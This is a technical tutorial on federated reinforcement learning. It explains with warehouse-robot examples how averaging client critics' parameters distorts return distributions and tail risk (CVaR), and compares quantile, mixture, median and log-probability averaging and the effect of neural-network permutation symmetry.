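# How averaging model parameters in federated reinforcement learning loses information about returns and risk

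## Federated training, return distributions and tail risk

Federated reinforcement learning trains decision-making software at several sites at once without pooling their data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the federated version, each site trains its own copy of a model on its own experience, and a central server combines the copies, usually by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The method suits fleets of cars or robots, hospitals and household devices, where the data is private and no single site has enough of it. But averaging can erase something one site has learned, such as that a certain action occasionally ends in disaster.

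Suppose a company runs delivery robots in several warehouses. At each moment a robot is in some state (its position, its load, the forklifts nearby) and takes an action, such as turning left or waiting. A reward follows: perhaps 10 for a delivery, −1 for a wasted step, a large negative number for a collision. The policy is the model that chooses the action, or gives each possible action a probability. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given point on, with later rewards counting for less:

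$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 made three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

A second model, the critic, predicts the return that will follow a given state and action. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes how actor-critic methods train the policy and the critic together. An action becomes more probable when its predicted return is above the policy's average for that state, and less probable when it is below. Errors in the critic's predictions therefore lead to errors in the robot's actions.

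### The federated round

Each warehouse is a client. The standard procedure is FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. One round goes like this:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters to the clients, or to a random fraction of them.
2. Each client trains the model on its own experience, usually for many steps, because communication is slow and local computation is cheap.
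3. Each client uploads its changed parameters.
4. The server takes a weighted mean of what it has received.
5. The server broadcasts the mean, each client starts again from it, and the next round begins.

If client $i$ uploads parameters $\theta_i$, step 4 is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

McMahan and colleagues set each weight to the client's share of the data. If three warehouses have gathered 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 steps of experience, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If a parameter has the values 2, 1 and 0.5 at the three sites, its new value at every site is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. The server averages each parameter separately, regardless of what the parameter does.

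The states, actions and rewards never leave the warehouse. Privacy is still imperfect, because uploads can leak data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update shows exactly which words a user typed. But the server never receives any returns, so it cannot look up whether a warehouse had three collisions last month. Any information about risk that it passes on must already be in the parameters.

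Most of the trouble with averaging arises because clients' environments differ, either in their transition probabilities (where an action leads) or in their rewards. This is called environment heterogeneity. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which only the transitions differ, as for drones flying in different winds. One of its measures adds up, for a given state and policy, how far each client's next-state probabilities are from the average client's, then takes the largest such sum over all states and policies. Suppose a robot on a certain route has an accident with probability 0.1 at one warehouse and 0.3 at another. The average is 0.2, so each warehouse is off by 0.1 on "accident" and by 0.1 on "no accident", and the sum for that state is 0.4.

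Differences between clients' environments cause problems even when the only goal is to maximize expected return. Jin and colleagues prove that in some federated problems, no single policy is best on average across clients for every starting point. They also prove that their rule for averaging tables of expected returns converges to the right answer for an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the mean of the clients', which may not match any client's real environment.

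### What an expected return leaves out

A warehouse robot at a junction can take a long aisle or a shortcut. The long aisle always gives a return of 8. The shortcut gives 10 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it ends in a collision and a return of −10. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the same as for the long aisle. An expected-value critic outputs only this number, so it gives both actions the same value. If the company raises the delivery reward slightly, the critic will give the shortcut a higher value, although most warehouse managers would not prefer it.

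The two actions differ in their return distribution, which is the set of possible returns and their probabilities. The long aisle's distribution is a single spike at 8, while the shortcut's is multimodal, with clusters at 10 and −10 and nothing near its mean.

A critic can learn such a distribution because returns obey a recursive rule. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

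$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A') .$$

The $D$ above the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". Sampling a return from state $s$ and action $a$ means drawing the immediate reward, the next state $S'$ and the next action $A'$, then drawing a return from there, multiplying it by γ and adding it to the reward. The reward, the transition and everything that happens afterwards can all be random. For example, a robot one step short of the junction receives a reward of −1 for the step and then takes the shortcut. With γ = 0.9, its return is −1 + 9 = 8 with probability 0.9 and −1 − 9 = −10 with probability 0.1. The two clusters of returns are slightly closer together than at the junction, but still separate. The ordinary Bellman equation replaces every term by its expectation and gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is neither of the robot's possible returns.

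Bellemare and colleagues saw the same thing in the video game Space Invaders. For actions that fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game, their critic put substantial probability on a return of zero and kept this "losing" outcome separate from the "survival" outcome. The spread of a return distribution describes chance in the environment and the policy, not uncertainty in the critic's estimate, so a critic trained on almost no data can output a narrow distribution that is badly wrong. Learning distributions improved their program's play, but the program still chose the action with the highest expected return, without accounting separately for bad tails. Using the distribution to avoid risk requires a further step, such as the CVaR method described below.

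### Two ways to store a distribution

A critic has a limited number of outputs, and there are two common ways to spend them.

A categorical critic fixes a list of return values in advance and outputs a probability for each. The version that Bellemare and colleagues tested most has 51 values evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The network produces one unrestricted score per value, and the softmax function turns the scores $\ell_j$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{\ell_j} / \sum_m e^{\ell_m}$. For the shortcut, a well-trained critic assigns probability 0.1 to −10 and 0.9 to 10. Because the range is fixed, the critic cannot represent a collision with a return of −100 and assigns its probability to −10, the lowest value on the list.

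A quantile critic does the reverse. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fix the probabilities and let the values move. The critic has K outputs, each standing for a share 1/K of the probability, and output number k is its estimate of the return at probability level

$$\tau_k = \frac{k - \tfrac12}{K}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K .$$

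With K = 10, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For the shortcut, the first output should be −10 and the other nine should be 10. Training produces these values with a lopsided penalty. For the output at level 0.05, an observed return below the prediction has weight 0.95 and one above it has weight 0.05, so the prediction settles where about 5% of returns fall below it.

A quantile critic doesn't need a range of returns fixed in advance, which is an advantage when we don't know how bad an accident could be. But it misses rare disasters if K, the number of outputs, is too small. With K = 4, the lowest quantile level is 0.125 and the collision has probability 0.1, so all four outputs are 10. The critic misses the collision entirely and also gets the mean wrong. In general, the lowest level is 1/(2K), so the critic misses any disaster with a probability below that, which is 1% for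 K = 50.

### Measuring the tail and the distance

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its definition starts from the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_u(Z)$, the smallest return $z$ for which the probability of getting $z$ or less is at least $u$. As *Return Capping* (2025) and most recent work on risk-averse reinforcement learning write it,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du .$$

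The shortcut can be treated as ten equally likely outcomes, one at −10 and nine at 10. At α = 0.1, only the worst outcome counts, and CVaR is −10. At α = 0.2, the worst two count, and CVaR is (−10 + 10)/2 = 0. At α = 1, all ten count, and CVaR is the ordinary mean, 8. The long aisle has a CVaR of 8 at every α, so a risk-averse robot takes it for any α below 1. CVaR is easy to estimate with a quantile critic by averaging the outputs whose levels do not exceed α.

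The common description of CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the value at risk is correct for continuous distributions. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that it fails when single outcomes have positive probability, as rare disasters do. Here the value at risk at level 0.2 is 10. Every outcome is at or below 10, so the description gives the mean of all outcomes, which is 8, but the correct CVaR is 0.

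Value at risk on its own would be a poor guide. As *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) points out, it takes no account of how bad things get beyond the threshold. Make the collision cost 100, and the value at risk at level 0.2 is still 10, while CVaR drops from 0 to −45. (That paper counts costs, so its bad tail is the upper one. With returns, lower is worse.)

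Comparing two critics requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For returns, which lie on a line, it has a simple form. Let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the quantile function of the first distribution, the return at probability level $u$, and $G^{-1}(u)$ that of the second. Then

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\right| du ,$$

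the area between the two quantile functions when both are drawn on one graph. Between the long aisle and the shortcut, the curves are 18 apart on the lowest tenth and 2 apart on the rest, so the distance is 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6. The expected returns differ by nothing.

This distance is also the reason for the half in $(k-\tfrac12)/K$. Dabney and colleagues prove that outputs at those levels approximate the true distribution more closely, in Wasserstein distance, than any other K equally weighted values. The closest approximation is not always the safest, because it can leave out a dangerous outcome. In the K = 4 case above, dropping the collision leaves a distance of 2 from the true distribution, whereas setting the lowest output to −10 would leave a distance of 3, because it would give the collision a probability of 0.25.

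The definitions of CVaR and Wasserstein distance imply that the CVaR values of two distributions at level α differ by at most their Wasserstein distance divided by α. For a collision with probability 0.01, a critic that always predicts a return of 10 has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.2 from the true return distribution, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is wrong by 20, the largest error this bound allows.

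### Losing the distribution before averaging, and losing it through averaging

Suppose the shortcut from the earlier example exists at two warehouses with equal weights. At warehouse A, it is safe but slow and always gives 8. At warehouse B, it is the same gamble as before and gives either 10 or −10.

Suppose first that both sites use expected-value critics. Both critics learn the value 8, and if averaging preserves that prediction, the shared critic also outputs 8, which is the correct expected return for both sites. This output doesn't reveal the collision at B. B's own critic learned only the mean, so that information was missing before the server averaged the critics, and no other method of combining the two uploads could recover it.

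Now suppose both sites use quantile critics with ten outputs. A learns ten 8s, while B learns one −10 and nine 10s, so B's uploaded model includes the collision. Assume for simplicity that averaging the parameters also averages the outputs, as it does when the critic is a table of numbers. The shared critic then has a lowest output of −1 and nine outputs of 9. Its mean is still 8, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1, when the true figure is 8 at A and −10 at B. Neither warehouse produces a return of −1 or 9. Here, averaging itself lost information that B had learned. Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026) call this effect mean-smearing in *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*.

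The two losses are easy to confuse because both leave the shared critic with too little information about disasters. The complaint that federated reinforcement learning is "mean-oriented", which Millard and colleagues also make, covers both, but they need different fixes. Giving B a distributional critic fixes the first loss but exposes B to the second, and a better averaging rule can help only with the second. The first loss also has milder forms that a distributional critic does not rule out: too few quantile outputs, a categorical range that stops short of the worst returns, or a client whose robots have not yet had a collision. To tell which loss has occurred, an engineer can inspect B's critic just before B uploads it. If the collision is already missing from the critic, averaging did not cause the loss.

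## What each averaging rule does to a critic's predictions

For critics that are linear in their parameters, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of averaging. A linear critic describes each state and action by a fixed list of numbers φ(s,a), called features, such as the distance to the next junction or the number of forklifts in view. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, θ·φ(s,a), and training adjusts the weights θ. A table with one entry per state and action is the special case in which every entry has its own feature. If all clients use the same features, then

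$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)\cdot\phi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(\theta_i\cdot\phi(s,a)\big),$$

so averaging the parameters averages the outputs. (Neural networks do not in general obey this equation.) The meaning of an averaged output then depends on what the critics output: expected returns, return values at fixed probability levels, probabilities, or the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

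The same invented example illustrates each averaging rule. Three warehouses have equal weight in the average, and each has the same shortcut. At two of them, the shortcut always returns 10. At the third, a serious collision occurs with probability 0.1 and makes the return −90; otherwise the return is 10. The figures below come from direct calculation, not from an experiment.

### Averages of expected returns

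The third warehouse's expected return is 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Well-trained expected-value critics therefore output 10, 10 and 0, and the shared critic outputs 6.67. That is the correct expected return for a robot that the company sends to one of the three warehouses at random, but it is wrong at each warehouse. If a detour always returns 5, the shared critic ranks the shortcut above it everywhere, including at the third warehouse, where the detour is better.

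Longer sequences of decisions add a further difficulty. For a fixed policy, let $\bar V(s)$ be the average over clients of its expected return from state $s$. Jin and colleagues point out that $\bar V$ need not be the value function of any environment. A single environment has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a federated problem may not, so the averaged values cannot always come from one environment. $\bar V$ describes a robot that goes to a random warehouse and stays there. Its future depends on which warehouse it is in, which the state does not include.

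QAvg, their rule for averaging tables of expected returns, does so again and again during training. Suppose every client starts a round from the same table $Q$ and makes one full update before the server averages. The new table is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_k(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big] = R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $P_k$ holds client $k$'s transition probabilities and $\bar P$ is their mean. The right-hand side is an ordinary update in the imaginary environment, which is why QAvg converges to that environment's values. The convergence theorem allows any fixed number of local updates between averages, provided that the learning rate shrinks over time, so that the clients drift apart less and less in each round. In effect, the robot in the imaginary environment moves to a random warehouse before every step.

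A robot that stays in one warehouse can earn a very different return from one that switches warehouses at every step. Suppose robots in warehouse 1 leave the loading dock by aisle A, which forklifts block, while aisle B is clear. In warehouse 2, robots leave by aisle B, which is blocked, while aisle A is clear. A delivery earns 10, a failed trip earns 0, and the discount factor is close to 1. Every robot that starts at the dock fails, so the dock's true value is 0 in both warehouses. But some robots start in the aisles, and from their trips the clients learn that aisle A is worth 0 in warehouse 1 and 10 in warehouse 2, and the reverse for aisle B. Both aisles therefore have a shared value of 5. The dock always leads to one of them, so QAvg gives it a value of about 5.

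The dock is a counterexample to a lemma in the paper, which states that $\bar V$ is never below the value in the imaginary environment. The proof assumes that an average of powers is at least the power of the average, which is true for non-negative numbers but can fail for transition matrices. The convergence theorem does not depend on the lemma, so QAvg still converges as claimed, but the table it converges to can overstate the clients' average return.

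A second lemma limits the size of the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\bar V$ and the imaginary environment's value differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\kappa_1$ is the measure of environment heterogeneity described earlier. The limit is zero when the environments are identical and grows in proportion to $\kappa_1$. It is also very loose. For γ = 0.9 and $\kappa_1$ = 0.4, it allows an error of 36, although no return in such an environment can exceed 10. At that discount factor it is informative only for $\kappa_1$ below about 0.11.

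In experiments, the damage was much smaller. Jin and colleagues made five noisy copies of one environment, trained QAvg on the copies and tested the result in the noise-free original. In randomly generated environments, the score fell from 35.42 to 33.29 as the share of noise rose from 0 to 0.8. In a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, it fell only from 133.97 to 133.65. But these scores are expected returns, which can be high even when a federated critic's predictions of rare disasters are wrong.

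### Three ways to average a distribution

Now let the clients use distributional critics, and suppose each has trained until it fits its own warehouse before the server averages once.

For quantile critics, write $Q_i(u)$ for client $i$'s output at level $u$. The shared critic's output is

$$\bar Q(u)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(u),$$

the quantile average. At every level below 0.1, the three warehouses' values are 10, 10 and −90, and their mean is −23.3. At every higher level all three values are 10. The shared critic therefore predicts −23.3 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. The probability of an accident is the third warehouse's own, but the accident costs a third of what it really costs, and no warehouse ever produces a return of −23.3.

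A categorical critic could store its probabilities directly, for instance in a table. If client $i$ gives return value $j$ the probability $p_{ij}$, the shared critic gives it

$$\bar p_j=\sum_i w_i\,p_{ij}.$$

This is the mixture average, the distribution you get by drawing a client at random and then drawing a return from that client's distribution. In the example, it preserves the severity of the −90 return but assigns it a probability of 0.1/3, or about 3.3%, which is a third of its probability at the third warehouse.

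In practice, a categorical critic's parameters determine its softmax scores, not its probabilities directly. Averaging the scores $\ell_{ij}$ gives

$$\bar p_j\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\ell_{ij}\Big)=\prod_i\big(e^{\ell_{ij}}\big)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\prod_i p_{ij}^{\,w_i}.$$

The last step holds because $e^{\ell_{ij}}$ is $p_{ij}$ times a constant that is the same for all of client $i$'s return values. The result is the log-probability average, a geometric mean rescaled to sum to 1.

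In a geometric mean, one factor close to zero pulls the product down. If the two safe clients gave −90 a probability of exactly zero, the shared probability would be zero whatever the third client had learned. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but if the safe clients give −90 a probability of 0.1%, its score is 6.91 below the score for 10 at each safe client and 2.20 below it at the third. The mean gap is 5.34, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% for −90. The mixture of the same three critics gives it 3.4%.

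The 0.5% estimate is also unstable. If the safe clients lower their figure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the log-probability average falls to about 0.1%, while the mixture hardly changes. Training will lower their figure, because every return of 10 at a safe warehouse pushes the score for −90 slightly lower, with no lower limit. The shared estimate of collision risk therefore depends on how long the safe clients have trained, even though their data contains no collisions.

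### Mean or median at each level

Several authors recommend combining distributions by a Wasserstein barycenter instead of by averaging. For returns, which lie on a line, the two are closer than the names suggest. The barycenter with exponent $p$ is the distribution that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\int_0^1\big|Q(u)-Q_i(u)\big|^p\,du .$$

Each probability level contributes separately to this sum, so we can minimise level by level. At level $u$, we choose the $q$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i|q-Q_i(u)|^p$. These values never decrease as $u$ rises, so they form a valid quantile function. *p-Wasserstein Barycenters* (Brizzi, Friesecke and Ried, 2024) proves that this method gives the minimiser for continuous distributions and every exponent above 1.

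For $p=2$ the best $q$ is the weighted mean, so the Wasserstein-2 barycenter is the quantile average. *Risk Measures Estimation Under Wasserstein Barycenter* (Arias-Serna, Loubes and Caro-Lopera, 2020) uses this result to combine models of financial risk. For $p=1$ the best $q$ is the weighted median, as Millard and colleagues note. Brizzi and colleagues show that, for very large $p$ and equal weights, the best $q$ approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest client values.

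In the three-warehouse example, the values at levels below 0.1 are 10, 10 and −90. Their mean is −23.3, their midpoint is −40 and their median is 10, so the median rule removes the disaster (−90) from the prediction.

| Critic | Lowest predicted return | Its probability | Expected return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each safe client | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Third client | −90 | 10% | 0 | −90 |
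| Average of expected returns | none predicted | – | 6.67 | not available |
| Mixture average | −90 | 3.3% | 6.67 | −56.7 |
| Quantile average (Wasserstein-2 barycenter) | −23.3 | 10% | 6.67 | −23.3 |
| Median rule (Wasserstein-1 barycenter) | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Log-probability average, if safe clients give −90 a probability of 0.1% | −90 | 0.5% | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Millard and colleagues write that Wasserstein barycenters, unlike Euclidean averages, "preserve geometric structure of distributions, including modes and tails". This is wrong as a general claim about tails. The Wasserstein-1 barycenter in the table has no bad tail, and would have none even if the collision penalty were nine million instead of 90. The Wasserstein-2 barycenter keeps a tail, but it is only a third as deep as the true one.

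For linear quantile critics, averaging the parameters produces the Wasserstein-2 barycenter, so the contrast with Euclidean averaging also disappears. Millard and colleagues illustrate mean-smearing with a bandit, a problem with a single decision and an immediate reward, and compare parameter averaging with the Wasserstein-1 barycenter. To the extent that their networks behave linearly, they are comparing a mean with a median.

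In their comparison, they report that parameter averaging created modes that no client had, and that the median did better on modes. Suppose one client returns 0 with probability 0.3 and another returns 0 with probability 0.6, and both return 10 otherwise. Between quantile levels 0.3 and 0.6, one client's value is 10 and the other's is 0, so the quantile average puts a probability of 0.3 on a return of 5. The averaged critic therefore has three modes, although each client has only two. Except when clients are evenly split, a median is always a value that some client supplied at that level, so it does not create returns halfway between the clients'.

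But the median rule follows the majority of the weight. A client with less than half can be outvoted at every level, as the third warehouse is, and one with more than half determines the entire result. If the third warehouse had 60% of the data and the server weighted by data, the median rule would predict its collisions at the two safe warehouses too. Millard and colleagues try to preserve bad tails by giving more weight to the distributions that have them.

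*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of work on pooling forecasts, reports that many forecasters like the median because extreme forecasts affect it less than they affect the mean. It traces the subject back to Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox and found the middle one to be within nine pounds of the truth. An ox has only one weight, so a guess far from all the others is probably a mistake, and ignoring it is often sensible. Even for such problems, the review finds little agreement on whether the mean or the median does better. Warehouses, however, can differ in their true collision rates, so a critic whose predictions are far from all the others' may be accurate about its own site.

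### What happens to CVaR

For any set of clients, two facts about CVaR hold at every level α.

The CVaR of the quantile average equals the weighted average of the clients' CVaRs. This follows from the definition in one line:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar Q)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(u)\,du=\sum_i w_i\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i).$$

In the example, (10 + 10 − 90)/3 = −23.3.

The CVaR of the mixture is never higher than that. To see why, think of CVaR at level α as the lowest mean that we can reach by selecting outcomes with a total probability of α. From each client's distribution, select that client's own worst fraction α. Within the mixture, these outcomes have a total probability of $\sum_i w_i\alpha=\alpha$, and their mean is $\sum_i w_i\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i)$. That is one permissible selection from the mixture. The worst selection has a mean at least as low, so

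$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{mixture})\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i)=\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar Q).$$

The gap appears when one client's tail is much worse than the others'. At α = 5%, taking the worst 5% from each warehouse gives a selection that is two thirds returns of 10. The mixture's own worst 5% includes every −90, with a total probability of 3.33%, and the remaining 1.67% is returns of 10. Its mean is (3.33 × (−90) + 1.67 × 10)/5 = −56.7. At α = 10% and above, the two selections have the same mean.

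The difference between the rules grows with more clients. Suppose 99 warehouses are safe and one has the risky shortcut. The quantile average never predicts a return below 9, so its CVaR doesn't reveal the disaster at any α. The mixture gives a return of −90 a probability of 0.1%. Its CVaR is 8 at α = 5%, which also looks harmless, but −90 at α = 0.1%. An engineer who suspects a rare disaster can therefore find it in the mixture by using a smaller α.

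The mixture still can't replace the risky client's own critic. The mixture's CVaR of −56.7 is correct for a robot that may end up at any of the three warehouses, but a robot that works at the third has a CVaR of −90. A mixture can also have a lower CVaR than any of its clients. For example, if one client always returns 0 and another returns −10 with probability 0.025 and 100 otherwise, their CVaRs at α = 5% are 0 and 45, but their equal mixture has a CVaR of −2.5. The second client's worst 5% includes returns of 100 that offset its losses, while the mixture's worst 5% includes only returns of −10 and 0.

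### Modes, tails and shape

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) plots two normal distributions that show the same differences, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 and the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. Their mixture has separate peaks at 1 and 3. Quantile averaging of normal distributions averages their means and standard deviations, so at equal weights it gives a normal distribution with a single peak at 2 and standard deviation 0.375. If the two distributions are clients' predicted returns, a return of 2 is rare for both, since it lies four standard deviations above the first client's mean and two below the second's. Yet it is the most likely return under a shared critic that averages quantiles, with about twenty times the probability density it has in the mixture.

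The log-probability average has a single peak as well, but elsewhere. A geometric mean of two normal densities is again normal, and the narrower client has more influence on it. At equal weights the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.32. So this rule does not even preserve the expected return, which is 2 on average across the two clients. (The median rule has no definite answer here, because with two equal clients every value between theirs is a median.)

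Normal distributions also have a simple formula for CVaR, which Arias-Serna and colleagues give for losses. For returns, with the bad tail at the lower end, it becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=m-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $z_\alpha$ the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. At α = 5% the fraction is 2.06. The clients' CVaRs are 0.48 and 1.97, and the quantile average has 1.23, exactly halfway. The mixture has 0.56, close to the worse client, because nearly all of its worst 5% comes from there.

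Fakoor and colleagues collect several results that hold beyond this example. The mixture and the quantile average always have the same mean, and the quantile average never has the larger variance. In the three-warehouse example, its standard deviation is 10, compared with 18 for the mixture. Its tails tend to be thinner. At each probability level, the density of the quantile average is a harmonic mean of the clients' densities, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest values. If one client has a heavier tail than the other, the mixture's tail is as heavy as the heavier one, up to a constant factor. The quantile average's tail is lighter than that, at least for a broad class of distributions that includes the normal.

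The mixture keeps each client's modes, but it makes them smaller and can blur one into another client's if the two overlap. The quantile average keeps modes that occupy the same probability levels at every client. If the levels differ, it places probability in the gaps between modes.

The quantile average is a good choice when the clients' return distributions are shifted or stretched copies of one another. Suppose three warehouses have the same risky shortcut but aisles of different lengths. The returns are 10 or −10 at the first, 8 or −12 at the second and 6 or −14 at the third, and the lower return has probability 0.1 at each. The quantile average is 8 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. This plausibly describes a single warehouse, and its CVaR at α = 10% is within 2 of every client's. The mixture has six possible returns and doesn't describe any one warehouse. If the shifts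 between warehouses were as large as the gap between success and collision, the mixture's success and collision returns would also overlap.

*Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (Peng, Stijven and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with five two-peaked distributions of identical shape. The barycenter of these distributions has two peaks, but the average of their densities loses that shape. Fakoor and colleagues note that, among rules that work level by level, only quantile averaging preserves shape in this sense for every such family. The median rule fails because it can take one client's value at one level and another's at the next.

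Quantile averaging can still understate how severe an accident is, even when it keeps the distribution's shape. The original three-warehouse example shows this, if we count a constant return as a copy stretched by zero. Let X be 0 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The third warehouse returns 10 + X, and the safe ones return 10 + 0·X. The quantile average is 10 + X/3, which has the same shape as the third warehouse's distribution, but the loss from an accident is only a third as large. So quantile averaging is a reasonable choice when the clients' accidents are about equally likely and equally severe, and a poor one when a single client has accidents that the others do not.

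All of this assumes that each client knows its own return distribution. Peng and colleagues show that a small sample's lower-tail quantiles are generally too high, and that averaging over more units does not correct this bias. In a simulation with 1,000 distributions and seven observations from each, the averaged quantiles were far from the true values, especially in the tails.

Suppose 1,000 warehouses have the third warehouse's shortcut, and each critic has learned from only seven trips. About 48% of the warehouses will have had no collision, so their critics output 10 at the 5% level. The others output −90. Averaging these values gives a shared output of about −42, although the correct value at every site is −90. Averaging probabilities avoids this bias because the observed collision rates, which vary between warehouses (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on), average close to the true 0.1.

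### Averaging after every step

So far, each client has trained to completion before the clients average their parameters once. If they instead average after every small training step, a quantile critic ends up with very different predictions.

In quantile regression with learning rate η, the output $q$ at level τ moves up by ητ when the observed return is above it and down by η(1−τ) when the return is below. If $F_i(q)$ is the probability that client $i$'s return falls below $q$, the expected movement at client $i$ is η(τ − $F_i(q)$). The server averages the movements:

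$$\eta\Big(\tau-\sum_i w_iF_i(q)\Big).$$

The sum is the probability of a return below $q$ in the mixture. The shared output therefore converges to the mixture's quantile rather than the average of the clients' quantiles.

The difference is large for a critic whose lowest level is 0.025. Suppose its output at that level lies between −90 and 10, and the clients' parameters are averaged after every step. The two safe clients each push the output up by 0.025η per step, and the third pushes it down by 0.075η. The net push is downward, so the output settles near −90. If each client instead trains to completion before averaging, the safe clients reach 10, the third reaches −90, and the average is −23.3. As the clients take more local steps per round, the value where the output settles rises from −90 towards −23.3. The same argument applies to softmax scores, where averaging after every step leads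 to the mixture and averaging finished critics leads to the log-probability average.

The calculation covers a single decision with small learning steps and ignores random noise. When returns build up over many decisions, each client computes its training targets from the shared critic, so the critic again learns the mixture for QAvg's imaginary environment, in which a robot changes warehouse before every step. At the loading dock, it would predict a delivery with probability one half, although every robot that sets out from there fails. Averaging more often also gives up FedAvg's main practical advantage, infrequent uploads.

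## Why averaging neural networks is not averaging their predictions

Two clients train the same small network, and both arrive at the function f(x) = x. The network has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and the output is a weighted sum of the two results. Because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), one unit has to handle positive inputs and the other negative inputs, but it makes no difference which does which. At client B, the units happen to have the opposite roles from those at client A:

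| Network | Weights into the two units | Weights out of the two units |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Client B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For an input of 3, both clients output 3, so any average of their predictions is also 3. Averaging their parameters equally gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. If B's share of the average is λ, the averaged network outputs (1 − 2λ)²x. With two clients ordered like A and one like B, the output is a ninth of the correct value.

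Linear critics cannot fail in this way. In the warehouse examples, averaging did harm because the clients had learned different returns, but here the clients agree completely. The failure can also be hard to notice. If both networks add a constant 5 to their output, the averaged critic gives every state the value 5, which looks plausible but doesn't distinguish a safe aisle from a dangerous one.

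### Interchangeable units and loss barriers

Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. For any permutation matrix $P$, replacing the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2P^\top$ leaves every output the same. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings at about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 units.

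Training settles on one of these orderings by chance. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither the usual random starting weights nor gradient descent favours any ordering, so independent runs assign the same feature to different units. Units can also differ in scale, because doubling the weight into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of ½ in one client, and ½ and 2 in another, both versions multiply a positive input by 1, but the averaged unit multiplies it by 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. Mismatched scales can therefore inflate predictions, while mismatched orderings tend to shrink them.

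Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier, which is the largest increase in loss on the straight line between two networks:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)-\lambda L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

In the two-unit example with inputs of 1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, both clients have a loss of 0 and the averaged network has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

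Squared error and the asymmetric penalty used to train quantile critics are both convex in the prediction, so the average of the clients' predictions can never have a higher loss than the clients have on average. If the barrier is positive, the averaged network therefore does not output the average prediction. If the barrier is near zero, the two outputs may still differ, because the loss is averaged over inputs and large errors in a few rare states may hardly change it.

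Ainsworth and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch before averaging by reordering one network's units to match the other's. Their algorithms compare either the units' activations on shared data or the weights themselves. They merged independently trained image classifiers with no barrier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but the networks had to be very wide, 32 times the normal width for one standard design. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report that for the same design at normal and double width, the barrier remains large even after alignment.

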